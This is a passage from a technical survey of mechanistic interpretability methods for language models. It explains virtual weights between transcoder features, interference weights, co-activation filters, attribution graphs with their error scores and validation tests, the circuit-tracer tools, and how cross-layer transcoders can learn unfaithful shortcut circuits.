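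*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes whether raw neurons are adequate as "unsettled". It contrasts the findings of Arora and colleagues with an earlier report that neurons did worse than transcoder features on measures of interpretability. But Arora and colleagues point out that the earlier comparison chose neurons by how active they were rather than by how much they affected the output. A very active neuron may have nothing to do with the behaviour being studied.

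The way neurons are selected also seems to affect how interpretable they are. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a 20-hour exploratory study of Gemma 2 2B, found that most neurons were hard to interpret and that many were active on 10–25% of tokens. Neurons with a high gradient score had sharper activity peaks, averaging 7.95 standard deviations compared with 4.13 for all neurons, and were easier to interpret when the prompts varied slightly. Random samples may therefore understate how interpretable a circuit's neurons are. But selection helps features too, as Marks and colleagues found that the features in their circuits were more interpretable than random ones.

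Practical tests don't clearly favour either neurons or dictionary features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons need no training and leave no reconstruction error, so they are a sensible first choice for finding one circuit in a model without a dictionary. Features have the stronger record when a good dictionary already exists and someone has to judge each node by eye, as in SHIFT.

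## Computing connections between features from weights

The feature circuits in the previous section have edges computed from gradients, which depend on the prompts a researcher chooses. Transcoders let researchers compute edges from weights instead. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream along one fixed direction and writes to it along another, so two weight vectors determine how strongly one feature feeds a later one. This weight graph is the same for every input. Training the transcoders still requires activations, and most of the methods below also use activations to work out which edges matter.

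### The virtual weight between two features

The formula for a virtual weight follows from the residual stream being a sum. Each feature i of a transcoder adds its decoder column times its activation, zᵢDᵢ, to the stream. A later feature j takes the dot product of the stream, x′, with its encoder row, E′ⱼ. If we ignore normalisation for now, the dot product applies to each term separately:

E′ⱼ · x′ ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ(Dᵢ · E′ⱼ) + terms from the embedding, the attention heads and the other MLPs

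Dunefsky and colleagues call zᵢ the input-dependent part of a feature's contribution and the virtual weight, Vᵢⱼ = Dᵢ · E′ⱼ, the input-invariant part.

If patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, that experiment doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same. The virtual weight from the English feature to the later one is fixed across prompts, so it gives the strength of that connection without another prompt, but it can't show whether the later feature's total input would pass its threshold.

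The same calculation works for tokens. Multiplying a feature's encoder row by every token's embedding gives each token's direct effect on the feature. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are pieces of European surnames, mainly Polish ones, so one can give the feature a plausible label from the weights alone.

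These calculations take little compute. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so transcoders with 16,384 features per layer have about 87 billion virtual weights between them. Each is a dot product of two vectors of 2,304 numbers. Computing all of them takes about as many operations as running the model on 80,000 tokens, though storing them at two bytes each would take 174 gigabytes.

To find a circuit for one prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues run the model, multiply the virtual weights by the activations, and keep the features that contribute most to a chosen feature. They then repeat this for each feature they kept. The method uses activations from that prompt but doesn't require a corrupted prompt or patching.

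The graph is only as accurate as the transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders were at least as accurate as SAEs at similar sparsity in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. In a blind test, they saw a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. However, Shi and colleagues note that published comparisons of accuracy conflict on which is better, and that researchers may tune the training recipe to suit their own method.

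### Why SAEs around an MLP don't give fixed edges

Suppose SAE features p and q come just before an MLP with a single neuron, n = ReLU(p + q − 1), and an SAE feature after the MLP takes n as input with a weight of 1.

| q | n when p = 0 | n when p = 1 | Effect of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The edge from p has a strength of 0 or 1 depending on q, so no single number describes it. A real MLP has thousands of neurons between the two features, and each responds differently to different inputs. Averaging the effect over many prompts gives one number, but it doesn't show the effect on any particular prompt.

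A transcoder also contains a ReLU, but each feature sums its inputs before applying it, so the nonlinearity acts inside the node and the weights of the edges into it stay fixed. The same is true of neurons in an ordinary MLP, so their virtual weights can be computed without a dictionary. In a gated MLP like Llama's, each neuron multiplies two separate projections of the residual stream, so one number per edge is not enough.

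### Circuit discovery without patching

Two slightly earlier papers from a group at Fudan University developed much of this approach. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid patching because it can give layers abnormal inputs and because the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of units. They trained dictionaries on the embeddings, attention outputs and MLP outputs of a 1.2-million-parameter transformer that had learned to make legal moves in Othello. They then traced features backwards by dividing each feature's input among the features in earlier layers.

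At each MLP, they held the activation function's factor constant at its value for the current input, an approximation that RelP later adopted. This removes the need for patching, but the edges through an MLP still differ from prompt to prompt because the factor depends on the input.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* by replacing the MLPs of GPT-2 small with transcoders. They call the result edge invariance, meaning that if one feature strongly promotes another on one input, it will probably do so on others, unless features with negative edges counteract it.

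One example is a feature that is active inside square brackets. A feature for the opening bracket promotes it, and a feature for the closing bracket suppresses it. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the opening-bracket feature contributed 103% of the activation at "2" and 314% at "3". The figure at "3" is so high because the inner bracket has just closed, and the closing-bracket feature subtracts most of what the opening-bracket feature adds.

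Ge and colleagues find a whole circuit with one forward pass and one backward pass. Most attribution methods finish the backward pass and then discard features with low scores. Ge and colleagues instead stop the gradient at low-scoring features during the pass, so earlier features get no credit for effects that pass through a discarded one. On 20 IOI prompts, circuits found this way consistently recovered more of the answer's logit than circuits of the same size found by discarding features afterward.

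Researchers can score a circuit without ablating anything, because the output of the pruned graph equals the sum of the contributions from its starting nodes. Avoiding ablation prevents backup heads from distorting the score. But the score applies to a graph with transcoders and fixed attention patterns, so it doesn't test how the original network would behave without the discarded parts.

### The example network and its largest weight

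In the three-input network, the clean input is (1, 1, 0), the corrupted input is (0, 1, 0), and t = ReLU(2a + b + 3c − 2). The weight graph puts c first:

| Feature | Virtual weight | Contribution on the clean input | Contribution on the corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying by the clean activations moves c from first place to last. It also keeps b, which patching missed.

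The edge from c might be important on other prompts, or it might be a side effect of fitting more features into the residual stream than it has dimensions. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and t reads it along (2, 1). If a writes along (1, 0), b along (0, 1) and c along (1, 1), their dot products with t's direction are 2, 1 and 3, the virtual weights in the table. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so c has to overlap with a, b or both. Units that read a or b will usually pick up some of c, whether or not this helps the network.

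### Interference weights

Researchers call such connections interference weights. They can be large even between features that never activate together, in which case they don't affect what the network does. Setting c = 1 alone would bring the sum above the threshold, so if c is ever active, its edge is harmless only when another feature with a negative weight keeps t off.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, made a network in which they could identify these weights. It compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover each one:

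x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. The network only has to reproduce each feature, so the useful weights are the ones from a feature to itself, and the rest are interference. In two training runs from different starting points, the useful weights were large both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

In this first network, the useful weights were mostly larger than the interference, so a size cutoff would separate them fairly well. Olah and colleagues then trained a version with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which features also had to influence one another, and the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size. Real language models show signs of the same overlap, so keeping only the largest virtual weights can remove useful connections and leave interference.

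Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of interference. One is the difference between a network's weights and the weights it would have if it had enough room for every feature. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't make the network's predictions worse. Both are impractical to apply to every weight in a large model, because a dictionary with 30 million features has up to 450 trillion pairs of features to check. Olah and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it, but later work found the same problem in a trained language model.

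### Weighting connections by co-activation

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of several layers. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector and the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between.

They examined a feature that promotes the names of games in an 18-layer model. Many of its largest virtual weights came from features with no clear connection to games. To filter these out, they tried two corrections based on how often features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is a connection's average contribution over many tokens, counting only tokens where the later feature is active:

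ERA = Vᵢⱼ × average of (zᵢ if zⱼ > 0, otherwise 0)

Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so the second version gives more weight to tokens where the later feature is strongly active. This is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = Vᵢⱼ × (average of zᵢzⱼ) / (average of zⱼ)

If the small network sees its clean and corrupted inputs equally often, the results are:

| Feature | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
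|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections eliminate c, but only by running the network and finding that c is inactive. The ranking therefore no longer comes from weights alone, and it depends on which text the researcher uses for the averages.

These corrections also fix a problem of scale. Doubling a feature's decoder column and halving its activation leaves the transcoder's output unchanged but doubles every virtual weight from that feature, so the size of a raw virtual weight is partly arbitrary. Multiplying the weight by the feature's activation cancels the doubling.

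For the game feature, TWERA kept the sensible connections, such as one from a feature for ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated ones. But it also gave high scores to many connections with extremely small virtual weights. This suggests that TWERA does more than remove interference, and that its ranking depends heavily on which features are active together.

TWERA also handles inhibition badly. Suppose we add a new feature to the small network, and t turns off whenever the new feature is active. The two are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both zero however strong the connection is. Ameisen and colleagues warn that any filter based on co-activation will miss such connections.

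Another option is to look only at features that are active on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed features that promote numbers ending in 5. This is good evidence that the weights contain a readable algorithm, although activations were needed to find it. Addition is also unusually easy to study this way because they could test every case. They generally found connections between features hard to understand without a prompt.

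### How many virtual weights matter

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses two measures of how much individual virtual weights matter in the one-layer transformer that connects "IN" to "utions". Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's predictions. Helpfulness is how much removing it would increase the model's loss, so a weight with negative helpfulness makes predictions worse.

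The connection from "IN" to "utions" had about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the strongest connections from "IN", and it was harmful. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moved "E", the correct continuation in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", to second place. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were helpful, though. They promoted Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters.

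Another feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its direct weight from the line-break token is small. Its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. Attention gives the feature about the same input on line breaks as on other whitespace, and the negative weights keep it off on the other whitespace. Sorting weights by effectiveness revealed this pattern, partly because the calculation checks whether removing a weight would turn a feature on.

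Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness increased the loss from 3.38 by only about 0.01, and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1. In both cases, removing the smallest weights instead increased the loss far more. But measuring effectiveness took about 537 million tokens of activations, and even the pruned graph has tens of millions of connections.

A better measure might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%. They conclude that removing interference won't be enough to make this model's weight graph sparse, and that using a different set of units might help more.

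### WeightLens and CircuitLens

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use virtual weights for a more limited purpose, which is to label individual features. Their method, WeightLens, works through the layers in order. For each transcoder feature, it has three steps:

1. Multiply the feature's encoder row by every token embedding and keep the outliers as candidate tokens. An outlier has to be 4 standard deviations from the average in GPT-2 small, or 4.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.
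2. Compute the virtual weights from every feature in the earlier layers. Keep those at least 3 standard deviations from the average, and add the tokens that describe those earlier features to the candidates.
3. Run each candidate token through the model on its own, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

The third step uses activations, but only from single tokens, so WeightLens needs no dataset once the transcoders are trained. This check matters because the cutoff in the second step is fairly low. If virtual weights followed a normal distribution, about 22 of the 16,384 features in each earlier layer would exceed the positive cutoff by chance.

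WeightLens found at least one valid token for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. It worked worst in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where many features respond to context rather than particular tokens.

To assess the labels, Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a language model as a judge on about 250 features per layer. They compared WeightLens with two methods that write labels from the texts that activate a feature most:

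| Measure | Result for WeightLens in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|
| Clarity: can someone write text that activates the feature from the label alone? | Generally higher |
| Responsiveness: is the feature more active on text that fits the label? | Generally higher |
| Purity: is the feature active only on text that fits the label? | Lower than at least one method |
| Effect on output: does changing the feature change the output as the label implies? | Low for every method |

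The purity result suggests that WeightLens often finds one real cause of a feature's activation but misses others that depend on context.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also compared a weight graph with a graph for one prompt, "The team completed all". Both graphs included strong connections from the same two features, in layers 16 and 18, to a layer-20 feature that responds to the word "all". The layer-18 feature also responds to "all", and in both graphs it traces back to the same feature in layer 0.

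However, the layer-20 feature's top tokens by direct virtual weight were misleading. They were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. On the prompt, its largest input was the embedding of "all" (8.91), just ahead of the layer-18 feature (8.03). Direct token weights worked much better for the layer-18 feature, whose top tokens included "All", "all" and "ALL". This is a single example, and the researchers say they can't guarantee that the shared connections appear in every context.

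The single-token check can also reject good candidates. One feature in layer 3 responds to Python code for drawing graphs. A strong virtual weight connects it to an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", which makes sense, but neither word alone activates the layer-3 feature, so WeightLens drops both. It keeps "receptor", which activates the feature.

The team built a second method, CircuitLens, for features that depend on context. It relies much more on activations. CircuitLens selects 100 texts that activate a feature, from weakly to strongly, and calculates which earlier tokens contributed to the activation and through which attention heads. It hides the other tokens and groups the texts by the features and heads that contributed. A language model then describes each group. CircuitLens can also examine how a feature affects the text that follows. One feature in layer 21 is active on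 words like "on", but its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of".

CircuitLens produced its best labels when it drew its texts from 2.3 billion tokens. With 24 million tokens it was still competitive with the two comparison methods, and adding WeightLens made the results less dependent on the dataset. The smaller dataset required about 5 GPU-hours of one-time processing, plus 8 GPU-hours for every 1,000 features. At that rate, labelling all 426,000 features in Gemma 2 2B's transcoders would take about 3,400 GPU-hours.

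### Training most virtual weights to zero

Instead of filtering a dense weight graph, one can train the dictionary to have few connections. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, does this by giving each virtual weight a mask, Mᵢⱼ, which is either 0 or 1. A feature's input becomes

Σᵢ MᵢⱼVᵢⱼzᵢ

so an earlier feature with a mask of 0 contributes nothing on any prompt. Training has four aims: to reconstruct the model's activations with the ordinary dictionary, to reconstruct them with the masked version, to keep the two versions similar, and to set as many masks as possible to 0. The method uses activations throughout training, but afterwards the set of connections is fixed.

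A trained mask has an advantage over ERA and TWERA because it can keep negative weights even between features that are never active together. Training keeps a connection if it improves the reconstruction. The mask can also remove a large weight that does nothing useful.

Drori tested the method on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 features in each dictionary and 200 million tokens of training text. In the run that Drori examined most closely, a typical feature had about 100 incoming connections, out of thousands possible. Many of these connections made sense. For instance, a feature for biographies had inputs that led back to a feature for words like "university". Others didn't make sense, such as a connection from words like "digital" and "visual" to a feature for the text after a "y".

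A hundred connections is still a lot to read, and many were near-duplicates. One feature, for capitalised words after "of", had 169 inputs, most of which seemed to represent "of" in different contexts. The dictionary had split what might have been one useful feature into many narrow ones, and masking can't merge them.

The reconstruction was also poor. Many features never became active, but this happened in ordinary dictionaries too, so sparse connections were probably not the main cause. Errors built up from layer to layer even with every connection in place. Drori doubted that the graph offered much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs, but didn't compare the two.

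Scaling up is difficult because every possible connection needs a mask during training. Two dictionaries of 4,096 features need 16.8 million masks, and the number of dictionary pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Drori suggests using co-activation to choose about 1,000 candidate connections per feature and training masks only for those. That would save memory, but it could again miss inhibitory connections, since features that suppress each other are rarely active together.

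### What attention and normalisation leave out

The virtual weights so far cover only direct paths through the residual stream at one token position. A feature can also affect a later token through an attention head. Its contribution is then

attention weight × zᵢ × (WDᵢ · E′ⱼ)

where W is the fixed matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. The last factor is another virtual weight, but each head has its own, and information can pass through several heads in turn. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so two features can have thousands of fixed connections between them. The prompt determines how much each one matters, because it determines the attention weights.

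The methods in this section mostly take those attention weights from the original model. Drori's masked dictionaries do so on every prompt, but the basic virtual weights of Ameisen and colleagues leave out paths through attention.

Ge and colleagues analyse separately why a head attends to a particular token. In a prompt where "WebM" appears twice, they studied a feature that is active on the second "Web" and promotes "M". A feature for the first "M" supplied 35% of its activation, and most of that input came through one attention head. To explain why the head attended to the first "M", they divided its attention score among pairs of features, one from each of the two tokens. The main pairs matched a feature for "Web" at the current token with a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the first "M". Each pair has a fixed weight, but the softmax normalises the score against those of all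 the other tokens, so the attention weight depends on the whole prompt.

Normalisation causes a smaller problem. It divides all of a feature's inputs at a token by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it can determine whether the feature becomes active. In the small network, t is active on the clean input because its weighted inputs add up to 3, which exceeds the threshold of 2. If normalisation divided the inputs by 1.5, their sum would equal the threshold and t would be inactive, even though the virtual weights were the same.

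## Tracing a single prompt through a replacement model

A weight graph can't fully cover attention and normalisation because both change with the prompt. On any one prompt, though, they have definite values, which a researcher can record and treat as constants. Ameisen and colleagues do this to build an attribution graph, a graph for one prompt whose edges show how much each active unit contributes to later ones. Their method has seven steps:

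1. Train a cross-layer transcoder on the model's activations.
2. Substitute it for the model's MLPs.
3. Run the original model on a prompt and add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their values for that prompt.
5. Compute the edges by multiplying fixed weights by activations.
6. Prune the graph.
7. Change some features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

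The first step uses activations from about 3 billion tokens for the largest transcoder of an 18-layer research model and 16 billion for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steps 3 to 6 use activations from only one prompt and don't need a corrupted prompt.

### Replacing the MLPs

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x(l) is the stream at layer l and y(l) is the output of the MLP there, the transcoder computes

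z(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))
ŷ(l) = D(1→l) z(1) + D(2→l) z(2) + … + D(l→l) z(l)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and y at all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty:

penalty = λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · zᵢ)

Here ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature i's decoder columns end to end, and the researcher chooses the constants λ and c.

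The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. On average, 88 and 235 features were active on each token, and the normalised reconstruction errors were 11.5% and 21.7%, respectively.

The replacement model substitutes the transcoder for every MLP. Ameisen and colleagues found that its top prediction matched that of the original 18-layer model on 50% of prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for a similar transcoder in GPT-2 small. Errors build up because each layer of the transcoder reads a residual stream that earlier errors have changed.

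A model that differs from the original this often is a poor basis for explaining it, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They record the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction at every token, and add it back as a constant. These constants become error nodes, like those Marks and colleagues used with SAEs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show where the errors come from.

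The local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt. This is true by construction, however bad the transcoder is, so it is not evidence that the features describe the right computation.

### Why the edges are linear

After step 4, only four kinds of operation lie on a direct route from one feature to another:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
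| Residual stream | Adds vectors together |
| Attention head | Multiplies by a fixed matrix and a fixed attention weight |
| Normalisation | Divides by a fixed number |
| Error node | Adds a constant |

Doubling a feature's activation therefore exactly doubles its direct contribution to any later feature:

input to t = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ + constants

where aₛ is the activation of feature s, and wₛₜ adds up all the direct routes from s to t, including those through attention heads. The edge from s to t is aₛwₛₜ. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold, which applies after its inputs have been added up.

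Freezing the attention weights leaves out any effect a feature has on them. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and reaches t through a head with an attention weight of 0.5. If the other weights on the route multiply to 1, the feature contributes 1. Doubling its activation to 4 would double the contribution to 2 if the attention weight stayed the same. But in the original model, a stronger feature may also increase the attention weight. If that weight rose to 0.8, the contribution would be 3.2, so no fixed weight would describe the edge.

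In the three-input network, the calculation for the clean input (1, 1, 0) is

(2 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (3 × 0) − 2 = 1

The edges from a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0, and the bias of −2 leaves 1, which is the activation of t. The three kinds of graph compare as follows:

| Input | Weight graph | Attribution graph | Change in y when patched with its value from (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | −1 |
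| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 3 | 0 | 0 |

An attribution graph falls between a weight graph and activation patching. It has the same fixed weights as a weight graph, but the activations remove c. It also keeps b, which patching misses.

An attribution edge doesn't measure the effect of removing a unit. The edge from a is 2, but patching a lowers y by only 1 because t can't go below zero.

Attribution graphs also normally include only active features. On the corrupted input, t is inactive, so the graph omits it and can't show why y is 0. Ameisen and colleagues had this problem with Haiku, where features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer. To find the suppressed features, they compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". Explaining why a feature is inactive can still require a matched pair of prompts.

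A graph for one prompt may also not reveal the model's general algorithm. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

### Computing and pruning the graph

To find every edge into a node, the software runs one backward pass from that node's encoder row, treating the frozen parts as constants. It then multiplies the result by each earlier feature's decoder columns and activation. This method needs a separate pass for each target node, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features. Edge attribution patching needs only one backward pass because it measures every edge's effect on the same output.

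A common shortcut is to compute edges only for the most influential nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets the limit at 7,500 features and reports times from a few seconds for Qwen3 0.6B to a minute or two for the 14B version.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then

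B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the paths of every length, so its entries give each node's total influence on each later node. In the small network, a has two-thirds of the influence on t and b has one-third. Because of the absolute values, a feature that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it.

The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

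Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the grouped graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for the matching letter in the right position, which then promote "DAG". "National" has little influence, perhaps because it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph.

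### How much of the graph is error

Two scores measure how much of a graph its error nodes account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens along paths without error nodes. Graph completeness measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from something other than error nodes, so a graph gets partial credit when only some of that input comes from error nodes. Higher graph completeness is better, and the measure is unrelated to the completeness score for circuits.

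Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for one prompt in the 18-layer model, with 10 million features of each kind:

| Dictionary | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even with the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence on the output comes from errors.

The two graphs have almost the same completeness, so the large gap in replacement score probably comes from the number of steps in their paths. If about a fifth of the input to each node is error, the explained share shrinks at every step. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. As a rough check, 0.80^2.3 is about 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 is about 0.40, both close to the measured scores. Shorter paths seem to explain most of the cross-layer transcoder's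 lead, but they are an improvement only if the original model also takes few steps.

The replacement model has far more error on some prompts. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The features behind the refusal were visible, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated them. Lindsey and colleagues also found that error nodes block the important paths in many graphs.

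Making the replacement model's predictions more accurate doesn't necessarily raise its replacement score. In one experiment that Lindsey and colleagues describe, extra training of GPT-2 transcoders reduced the KL divergence from the original model from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improved scores slightly by choosing the most active features from all layers together, instead of a set number from each layer. This raised the average replacement score by 0.04 over 100 prompts and graph completeness by 0.008.

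Researchers can also build attribution graphs from ordinary neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction for the MLP outputs. The resulting model matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did. However, graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders, though not lower than graphs built from a second type of transcoder.

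Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. In the last third of the network, such features made up at least 40% of attribution graph nodes for all but one of the transcoder sets they tested. The other features varied more between training runs and were less accurate at reproducing the MLP's response to small changes. Edges between those features may therefore depend more on the transcoder's training than on how the model works.

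### Testing the edges

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation, work out how this changes the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, and run the original model from the end of that range. They freeze attention patterns during the test.

This procedure almost guarantees that a direct edge will pass. An edge from feature A to feature B comes from A's decoder, B's encoder and the frozen attention weights, and the intervention changes B's input through the same route. If the range ends at the layer that B reads, the result has to match. A more informative test is whether changing A affects a third feature through B, or changes the model's answer.

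Over 20 prompts, the team compared the graph's estimate of how much each feature influences later ones with the effect of removing it, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers, so the graphs are more reliable across a few layers than across many.

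Tests of particular behaviours were less exact. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and picked the range of layers with the largest effect. They often had to make activations negative, because setting them to zero wasn't enough to change the answer.

One test used 36 + 59, which Haiku normally answers with 95. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made it answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones column. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

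Goodfire tried the method on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had already found neurons that promote years later than the starting year. The team found many relevant features on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", but the results were messier than the earlier ones. Some influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and one contributed only when the starting year ended in 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd years, and was also active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons". Goodfire chose all the features from this one prompt, so a search over many prompts might find a cleaner circuit.

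### Open tools

The main open implementation is *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). It computes graphs, displays them, and lets users change features to see how the output responds. It comes with transcoders for these models:

| Model | Transcoders |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
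| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Cross-layer |

Gemma 2 2B runs on a free online GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory. People can also use the software in a browser on the website Neuronpedia. Lindsey and colleagues report that people had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the review.

For any other model, someone has to train the transcoders first. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open library for training them and building graphs from the results.

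### When two steps become one

Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths partly by merging repeated features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph represents with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it can hide real steps. For example, the cross-layer graph doesn't show the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature and the two groups then reinforcing each other, as they do in the per-layer graph.

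*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, studies the problem in a two-layer network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes

(p XOR q) AND (r XOR s)

where each input is 1 for true and −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(p − q − 1)
n₂ = ReLU(q − p − 1)
n₃ = ReLU(r − s − 1)
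n₄ = ReLU(s − r − 1)

If p and q differ, one of the first two neurons is 1 and the other is 0. If they match, both are 0. The other two neurons do the same for r and s. The second layer then computes

answer = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ − 1)

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four handled cases in which one of the pairs matched.

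A graph from this transcoder shows the inputs producing the answer in one step. But in the original network, the second layer depends on the first, and cutting the connection between them stops the network from producing the answer. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, recovered both steps.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. The concatenated vector has length √2, whereas the lengths for two separate features add up to 2. For N layers, the lengths are √N and N. The tanh in the penalty increases the single feature's advantage because it flattens as its input grows. If a method only limits the number of active features, the number of layers each one writes to doesn't count towards the limit. Training therefore favours one early feature that writes to all later layers, whether or not the original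 model has a step in between.

In an online discussion of the result, commenters questioned how much this matters. One cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. This commenter wanted to see inputs on which the transcoder gives the wrong answer, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. For example, the original network outputs 2 for (2, −2, 1, 1), even though r and s match, and the transcoder's training doesn't require it to do the same.

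One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs could give the correct product for every pair of numbers but compute it differently, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. Correct predictions are enough if the goal of finding a circuit is to predict what a model will do, but not if the goal is to learn whether the model computes an intermediate result.

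A second commenter pointed out that a single layer could compute the whole function and asked whether it was a problem that the transcoder did so. The researcher answered that a transcoder should show how the original network solved the task, and the original network used two steps.

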